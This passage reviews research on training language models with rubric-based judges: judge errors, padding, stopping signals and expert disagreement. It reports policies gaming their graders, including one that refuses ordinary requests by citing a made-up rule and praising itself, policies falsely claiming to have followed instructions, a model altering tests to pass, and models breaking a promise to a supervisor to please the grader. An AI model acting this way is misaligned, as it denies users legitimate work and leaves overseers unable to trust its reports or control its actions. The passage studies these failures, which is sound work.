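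A hurried human grader might also accept any of these replies, and the middle one is good advice. But a policy can earn the points for a thorough answer by writing sentences that only hint at one.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but each of the three patterns made up nearly the same share of it for both judges. These shares hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the patterns reflect basic limits of checking rubrics with language models. The sorting method may have contributed to the similarity, because one model described all the cases and a smaller one assigned them to categories.

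Surge advises keeping a drug, its dose and its frequency in one criterion, but this works only if the judge requires every part. In the Scale AI runs, the judge was instructed to give no credit unless the response met every part, yet crediting one of two required parts was its most common error, at 32.9 percent of cases. Splitting the criterion would remove this error but bring back partial credit for an overdose. A sensible compromise is to keep parts together when one without the other is dangerous, and to split them when each is useful alone, as with noting the time and passing it on. For criteria kept whole, rubric writers can extend Surge's flip test by deleting one part at a time from a good response and checking that the judge no longer gives credit.

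### Knowing when to stop

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. The self-internalization gap, as they call it, measures how differently the policy writes when given the rubric.

At each check, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds the words of those responses in two situations, with the rubric in view and with only the user's prompt:

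gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the policy gives each token a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap in log probability is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it. If the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the policy is no longer moving toward the responses it would write with the rubric, even if the reward is still rising.

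This works because the policy writes far better responses when it can see the rubric. The panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 of the points with the medical rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The responses written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so they were a steady target.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

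Using the gap to decide when to stop training had a modest practical benefit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of three sizes with the weak medical judge. Stopping where the gap was smallest gave scores at most 0.13 percent below the panel's best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent below when stopping where the training reward was highest. The reduction in computing time may matter more, although a developer has to train somewhat past the stopping point to recognize it. A developer also can't use the gap to detect anything the rubric leaves out, because its target responses are attempts to satisfy that same rubric.

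Developers can also look for a change in the responses. Wang and colleagues had a language model agent search the training logs of their six hacked runs and compare early responses with late ones, without access to the clean score. The best version of the agent came within 20 steps of the start of the hacking on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

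### When the gold standard is fooled

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment at Meta and Yale, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, as a "gold-standard" judge to score responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold standard's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning first. Each judge supplied the rewards for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold standard graded the policies along the way.

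Policies trained with judges that didn't reason ended with very high rewards but poor scores from the gold standard. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from the gold standard also rose, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

An ordinary audit on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted this difference. The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason had an alpha of 0.88 with the gold standard, slightly above the 0.86 of the 4-billion-parameter judge that did. A fixed set contains few of the odd responses that a policy learns to produce after hundreds of updates, so judges with similar scores on it can fail very differently in training.

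The steep improvement came from a more effective way of cheating. The researchers read responses from the Llama policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge and found that it was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused by citing a made-up rule against the task, then added a note praising its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 responses they inspected followed this pattern, and the gold standard gave such refusals high marks. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to target the trick, without success.

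This policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write, also scored highly with a different judge on a different test. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

The reasoning judges probably learned the gold standard's blind spot along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold standard's reasoning, the policies fooled only the training judge, as they had with non-reasoning judges. Closely imitating a better judge therefore protects against the imitator's own mistakes but not the better judge's. Similarly, a trick that all three members of a reference panel accept counts as genuine improvement in the exploitation rate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a person who read a few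 responses would have noticed the trick at once.

The experiment offers only limited evidence about rubrics. The team had the gold standard write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to a judge that didn't reason. This raised the judge's alpha from 0.42 to 0.61 before training and from 0.88 to 0.90 after training, but policies trained with the judge still exploited it. A judge that has to decide each criterion separately might have rewarded fewer refusals, because a response that declines to answer is unlikely to meet a criterion such as "tells the user to call emergency services immediately" unless the judge makes an obvious mistake.

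### Judges that check the evidence

Even a stronger judge has only the response as evidence, and some false credit comes from accepting the response's claims without checking them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a 4-billion-parameter judge a tool for running short programs. The judge uses the tool to check mechanical criteria such as word limits and assesses the rest by reading.

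One test prompt required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. The judge with the tool counted them and preferred the response with 16 in all six trials. The Rubric-ARM judge, which can only read the responses, preferred the one with 13 every time, and in one trial it wrote that only that response met the requirement.

The difference matters more once a policy trains on such verdicts. Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM's reward and tested it on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Of its 541 responses, 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from one before training. But the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent under strict checking. Policies trained with the new reward model made such claims at most twice, and their compliance rose to 76.0 percent.

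The tool may not explain the whole difference, because the two reward models also differ in how they write rubrics and in whether they compare responses or score them one at a time. The OpenRubrics judge has no tools either, yet a policy trained on its verdicts made only one such claim. A program can count words, but it can't tell whether a letter sounds sincere or whether advice suits the patient, which are the kinds of criteria developers hire experts for.

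An agent's actions leave records that a judge can check, but the CoreCraft judge read only the agent's final message. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Sauron, designed to check those records. One model searches the agent's log and final files for evidence about a criterion and proposes specific claims. Separate checks compare each claim with its source, and the judge marks the criterion as met only if verified claims support it. In one example, an agent said it had updated a spending report. The report listed $1,147 of Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48.

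On 2,586 criteria that people had graded, Sauron identified the unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's response. It also caught 97 percent of the faults planted by the researchers in other logs, with false alarms on 2 percent of clean logs. Grading the 2,586 criteria cost $298, or about 12 cents each. At that price, the more than 900,000 verdicts used in the medical run by Yazdani and colleagues would cost over $100,000. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron only as a grader, so their work doesn't show how well it grades when a policy trains against it.

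A much simpler check can also stop an exploit that someone has already noticed. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes a training run in which the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which confused the judge into accepting them. The developers added one general check on message style, and the exploit disappeared in later runs.

### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

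In all these cases, the policy could have picked up its habits without learning that a judge exists, because training made sentences that earned points more likely. A policy might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and producing that, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking.

A model that aims to please its grader is hard to detect because it behaves just like one that aims to help whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes. One copy of the model is trained on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy is trained on documents with the preferences reversed.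 If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

Researchers tested models from four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and weak on others.

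The team also ran a higher-stakes test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needs that tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

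These results don't show that training on expert rubrics has the same effect. They come from a single training run, the tests were mostly short programming tasks, and the grader in the invented documents was an automated code grader for verifiable rewards. A rubric changes with every prompt, so the policy may have less of a fixed preference to learn. But rubric judges consistently favor some qualities across prompts, such as complete coverage. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a useful strategy in many kinds of training. Their argument would apply to rubric judges, but they didn't test one.

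They did find that learning to exploit one grader can strengthen a model's general tendency to do so. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B that learned to pass programming tasks by altering the tests. In a conflict over coding style, that version's choices shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 points for the original model. If false credit from a rubric judge had a similar effect, replacing the judge partway through training would remove the old errors but leave a model that looks for new ones more readily.

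## How models exploit what a rubric leaves out

A reward can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose one reply to the stroke question reads, "Call an ambulance now, even though the symptoms are easing. Write down when they began and tell the crew." It earns 2.6 of 2.9 points on the original four-item rubric, or 0.90, losing 0.3 points because it leaves out the treatment window.

A second reply meets all four criteria and earns 1.0, so GRPO would favor it over the first. But it is twelve paragraphs long, lists risk factors, suggests an extra blood pressure tablet (which could be dangerous during a stroke) and doesn't mention the ambulance until paragraph ten.

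### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in their medical run with the strong judge, where false credit was low. The three models of the reference panel compared answers to 500 prompts from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

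| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In both medicine and science, the overall rating fell more than twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, which had the highest win rate, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a rubric. The medical policy gained about ten points on HealthBench, but the panel's overall rating of its HealthBench answers, given without a rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

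The judges without a rubric are also language models, and their instructions influence the result. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This instruction is sensible for medicine, but it sets in advance how completeness is weighed against accuracy. Different judges can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of the same problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from before and after rubric training, and neither judge saw a rubric. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answer from before training in 66 percent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 percent. On science questions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the answer from before training in 90 percent of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1 percent. The evidence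 that training made answers worse is therefore fairly strong in medicine and unsettled in science, and neither study had physicians or scientists compare the answers.

### Why rubrics mostly reward inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent.

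After training, the policy met 42.5 percent of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6 percent, but only 49.6 percent of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, probably because a sentence advising the user to see a doctor is easy to add. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The link between this imbalance and the worse answers is only a correlation. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a second policy on more balanced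 rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Language models wrote the rubrics in that run, but physicians' rubrics also favor inclusion over avoidance. In HealthBench, inclusion criteria carry 76.1 percent of the weight and avoidance criteria 22.5 percent. One reason is that a physician can work out what a good reply needs before seeing any replies, and that list is usually short, while the possible mistakes are unlimited. A reply about a stroke could recommend blood pressure tablets, a glass of water, a nap or a drive to the hospital, and each would need its own criterion. A general criterion such as "contains no false claims" covers them all, but the judge then has to rely on its own medical knowledge, which good rubric writers try to avoid.

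Some faults also appear only after the experts have written the rubric. The experts may have read the model's answers from before training, but the model can develop new habits during training, such as praising its own advice.

### Revising the stroke rubric

A physician who has seen the twelve-paragraph reply can correct the rubric by hand:

| Criterion: the response... | Weight | Short reply | Padded reply |
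|---|---|---|---|
| tells the user in its first sentence to call emergency services | 1.0 | met | unmet |
| tells the user to note when the symptoms began and to tell the medical team | 0.7 | met | met |
| explains that some stroke treatments work only in the first hours | 0.3 | unmet | met |
| avoids suggesting aspirin or any other medicine before help arrives | 0.9 | met | unmet |
| leaves out anything the family doesn't need before help arrives | 0.5 | met | unmet |

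The short reply now earns 3.1 of 3.4 points, or 0.91, and the padded one earns 0.29. The last criterion is needed because the policy could learn to put the ambulance first, drop the tablets and keep the other paragraphs. That version would score 0.85, but it would beat the short reply if the last criterion were worth less than the 0.3 points for the treatment window.

The revision covers only the faults this physician has seen. A reply that tells the family to give the father water, which he could choke on, would lose no points under the medicine criterion. Correcting thousands of rubrics this way would also take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the work.

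### Comparing excellent answers

A rubric can also leave out whatever separates an excellent answer from a good one, and this matters more as the policy improves. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), each group contained eight responses to the same prompt, and eventually all eight earned full rubric credit in 41.2 percent of groups. Within those groups, only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could still distinguish the responses.

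Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in ranking the best responses do the most damage. In the ideal case, training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response with a reward of 1.0 gets about 150 times the boost of one with 0.5. Training makes poor responses rare, so confusing two of them hardly matters, but confusing an excellent response with a good one changes what the model writes most of the time. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the top tenth of responses correctly performed nearly as well as a perfect reward once the trained model had moved moderately far from the original.

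The untrained policy rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues collect them from stronger models. A judge scores these responses with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring ones and revises the rubric to distinguish between them. In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eye, and each earned 18 of 20 points. The revised rubric required the response to say that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, which only one did. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

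They then trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with rubrics from different stages of this process. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished model built on the same base:

| Rubric | Health: wins | Health: HealthBench score | Finance: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
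| Revised with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
| Revised with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% |
| Revised with four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

The win rates may overstate how well the method works because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. The HealthBench scores are better evidence, since physicians wrote those rubrics. In longer runs, the revised rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

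The method probably does little to discourage padding. Only 6.6 percent of the revisions added penalties or prohibitions, and many of the others called for more content or explanation. Strong models' answers may also lack the faults that a policy develops in training. The rubrics Meta drew from published writing address padding more directly, because the team revised them until they favored an expert's selective introduction over a fuller replacement.

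### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria to an expert's rubric while the policy is learning. At each step, the method pairs eight of the policy's responses to a prompt with eight from an earlier version of the model. The language model o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight of these criteria to the rubric before computing the rewards.

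Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that requires only a mention of limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unneeded fact about the solubility of the product. Both get full marks, but the researchers want to reward the first addition and discourage the second. However, sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion based on this comparison could reward a false claim. No expert reviews the new criteria before they affect training.

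Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0 to 46.4 percent with fixed rubrics and to as much as 55.0 percent with added criteria. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the model scored 28.2 percent before training and 28.0 percent after training with fixed rubrics, so nearly all of the apparent gain from those rubrics came with longer answers. With added criteria, the corrected score rose slightly, to 30.4 or 31.5 percent, depending on which earlier version of the model supplied the comparisons.

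*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the simpler change of leaving a random selection of criteria out of the reward. Every response to a given prompt is scored against the same shortened rubric. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on a template that suits the full list, but it can't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main problem in medicine is that a weighted sum lets points for easy extras make up for a missing decision. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts. Its HealthBench score on the detailed rubrics for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria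 for that case, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in text.

The researchers also measured the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions. They recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name another relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
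| Add an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one more item gained far more than deleting the key advice lost.

The second column shows their remedy, protocol-level rubrics. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause naming something that makes the whole group fail. The judge gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

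On the original stroke rubric, one group could contain the ambulance and aspirin criteria (1.9 points) and another the timing and treatment window criteria (1.0). Grouping alone would make the problem worse, because the short reply would lose the whole second group for leaving out the treatment window and score 0.66, while the padded reply would still score 1.0. The padded reply would drop to 0.34 if the rubric also failed the first group whenever other material delays the call or the reply recommends any medicine.

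The model trained with protocol-level rubrics scored 35.0 on the detailed rubrics and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. The consensus score was about 11 points higher than with the weighted sum, but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The model's answers grew from an average of 3,000 characters before training to 9,800, because a response could still earn more reward by satisfying additional groups.

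Other versions of the reward help to identify what made the difference:

| Reward | Consensus criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with one general criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups, without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
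| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubrics, with the general criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The overall rating did as well as the protocol-level rubrics and needs no grouping, so it is the easier remedy to try first. The general criterion was that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers say the medical criteria are not the cause of the problem, but adding this criterion recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping. Missing criteria and the weighted sum both seem to matter, and correcting both gave the best result.

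The size of the fall depends on the judge. After training on the weighted sum, scores fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but by only 8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, agrees with physicians on the consensus criteria nearly as well as they agree with each other (a macro F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). The effect also varied by field. On a separate set of general criteria for appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing.

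Imitation avoided the fall altogether. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and it scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria. On the detailed criteria, it did about as well as the model trained with protocol-level rubrics. Imitation did much better here than in the medical test by Gunjal and colleagues. However, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points. When good answers are available, using rubrics to select answers for imitation may be safer than using them as rewards.

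*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a response gets no reward unless it meets every essential criterion, however many additional criteria it meets. This would stop a policy from giving up the ambulance criterion for easier points. It wouldn't affect the padded stroke reply, which meets every essential criterion, and all of a weak policy's responses could score zero.

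### Marking down unnecessary and false sentences

Shortening answers doesn't necessarily improve them, since a length penalty applies equally to useful and useless sentences. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum response length made the trained model's answers 42 percent shorter, but its score on the consensus criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalize particular sentences instead. They treat the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that a response includes. They add a measure of precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and true. The reward combines the two:

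reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall. This β is unrelated to the drift penalty in *Chasing the Tail*. The judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion splits one point of credit equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating advice earns nothing extra. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The judge checks separately whether each sentence is true.

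Both sentences of the short stroke reply are necessary and true, so its precision is 1.0. With a recall of 0.90 and β set to 1, its reward is 0.95. The padded reply has a recall of 1.0, but if only 6 of its 30 sentences are necessary and true, its precision is 0.2 and its reward is 0.33. This penalty doesn't require anyone to foresee the blood pressure tablets when writing the rubric.

Ryu and colleagues compared this reward with several others by training a 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the results, using the rubric for recall and no rubric for the comparisons with the untrained model:

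| Reward | Recall | Wins against untrained model | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
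| Precision and recall | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The third row is close to the experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues did not run. Giving more weight to the existing avoidance criteria barely helped, perhaps because those criteria don't cover most of the faults that the policy develops. Rezaei and colleagues' method of adding criteria during training also left the answers long and usually worse than the untrained model's. Raising β to 1.25 increased recall to 35.8, the same as the weighted sum achieved, but with answers less than half as long.

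The win rates call for some caution because the comparisons used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which explicitly favor short, accurate answers, and the new reward trains for much the same qualities. Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with instructions from Rezaei and colleagues. One variant of Ryu and colleagues' method, with precision criteria written before training, won 20.7 percent of the time under the original instructions and 88.6 percent under the new ones. The full method won under both sets, which makes its advantage over the untrained model more believable than any particular percentage.

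The method also depends on the rubric to decide what is necessary. "Don't give him anything to eat or drink" is good advice for the family of someone who may be having a stroke, because a stroke can make swallowing difficult. The stroke rubric has no criterion for this advice, so the judge would count the sentence as padding.

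## What is lost when experts disagree

Physicians could easily add a criterion about food and drink to the stroke rubric, and most would probably support it. Other disputes are harder to settle. If one physician accepts "get help right away" as advice to call an ambulance and another rejects it, the developer still needs a single verdict to check the judge against. Developers usually get one by taking a vote, averaging the scores, or having the physicians discuss the case until somebody gives way. The resulting label looks the same in the data as one that everybody agreed on from the start.

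The meaning of the label depends on why the experts disagreed. A vote will probably remove the mistake if one of them misread the reply. But if they have different views of good care, the vote only records which view had more supporters on the panel.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met HealthBench's consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was roughly 0.36.

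The analysis divided the variation in the verdicts by source. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest overall. The criterion explained 15.8 percent, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8 percent came from the individual case.

The 81.8 points include both disagreement between physicians and differences between responses that both physicians noticed, such as one reply mentioning an ambulance and another leaving it out. Judging by how often physicians disagreed, about 60 of the points are disagreement and about 22 are differences between responses.

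Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted when physicians would disagree. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the text of the response hardly helped. The clearest result came from labels that physicians had separately given to some of the prompts:

| Type of prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

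Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty did not change them. The second result is plausible because two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a reply admits the evidence is mixed.

Some of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the missing facts. Prompts that lack context probably get more criteria about asking for it, and HealthBench's context-seeking cases had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0 percent. The labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but the data can't show how much, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline samples a second time repeated their own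 diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

A month earlier, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that experts do differ systematically. They asked three certified psychiatrists with different backgrounds to rate, on eight five-point scales, 360 replies that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practicing on examples, and then each rated every reply alone.

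Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the intraclass correlation, and was 0.269 for all eight scales together. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The combined figure is not far below the kappa of 0.36 in HealthBench. The two measures are nearly equivalent for yes-or-no verdicts, so the two groups of experts may have disagreed to a similar degree.

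Jafari and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. However, it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. These gaps are modest on a five-point scale. Reliability was low partly because most replies received similar, fairly high ratings, which left little variation for raters to agree on.

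The ratings were most lopsided on the scale for how well a reply explained the limits of an AI system. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 92 percent of all replies a 2, and gave a 2 to 96 percent of the replies that rater A gave a 4. In interviews, C said that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

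The interviews also showed broader differences. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, since someone would have had to give up a reasonable clinical philosophy.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scale, however. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply that recommends a professional, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. If the rubric had separate yes-or-no criteria for stating the AI's role and recommending a professional, A and C would probably have agreed on what each reply contained. They would still have disagreed about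 how much stating the role should count, but the developer could have seen that disagreement and settled it openly when setting the weights.

The paper's account of rater C also conflicts with its appendix, which defines a 5 on the two harm scales as no harm. By that definition, C's high scores on those scales would make C the least worried of the three raters. The paper instead takes them as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere.

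Other studies show that clinicians can agree about suicide risk. Using a rubric that named particular behaviors, the clinicians in Bentley's study reached an alpha of 0.77 and gave unanimous ratings 74.7 percent of the time. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) likewise found narrow, case-specific items more reproducible than several broad ratings, such as how clearly a doctor explained things. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted 20 posts by suicide risk and agreed almost perfectly, with weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. Psychiatrists may therefore agree on how much danger a person is in and still differ about what a chatbot should say. Even in Bentley's study, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

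### Two schools and one average

A constructed example shows how experts can differ systematically even when the rater's identity explains almost nothing. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that life has felt hopeless for weeks. A directive reply gives the number of a crisis line and urges the user to call today. An exploratory reply asks what has happened and whether the user has thought about suicide before it suggests any service. A third reply blends the two. Psychiatrists from two schools rate them:

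| Reply | School 1 | School 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Exploratory | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Blend | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

On the first two replies, each school gives an average score of 3.5, so neither is stricter overall. An analysis like the one done on HealthBench would attribute none of the variation to the rater's identity, even though the schools disagree completely about which reply is better.

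The real data show some of this pattern. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians being strict about particular criteria, that strictness accounted for half of the criterion's 15.8 percent, about three times as much as general strictness. Among the psychiatrists, A's ratings were 0.55 points higher than C's overall and 1.69 points higher on the limits of AI, but C's were higher on both harm scales.

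The studies also asked for different kinds of judgment. HealthBench's physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that colleagues had screened for agreement. The psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy, and a rater's clinical philosophy has more influence on such ratings. Jafari and colleagues had only three raters, chosen for variety, so they can't tell whether C's views represent a school of thought or are C's alone. The HealthBench study is much better evidence of how often physicians disagree and how little general strictness matters. The psychiatrist study is more informative about why they disagree, because its researchers interviewed the raters.

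If these three replies form a GRPO group in training, the blend gets an advantage of 1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each, so the update favors the blend and discourages both schools' first choices. This may be a good result, since both schools find the blend acceptable and a cautious developer might have picked it anyway. But nobody decided that chatbots should answer this way. If some users need the number immediately and others will stop reading unless somebody listens first, the blend is second best for both groups.

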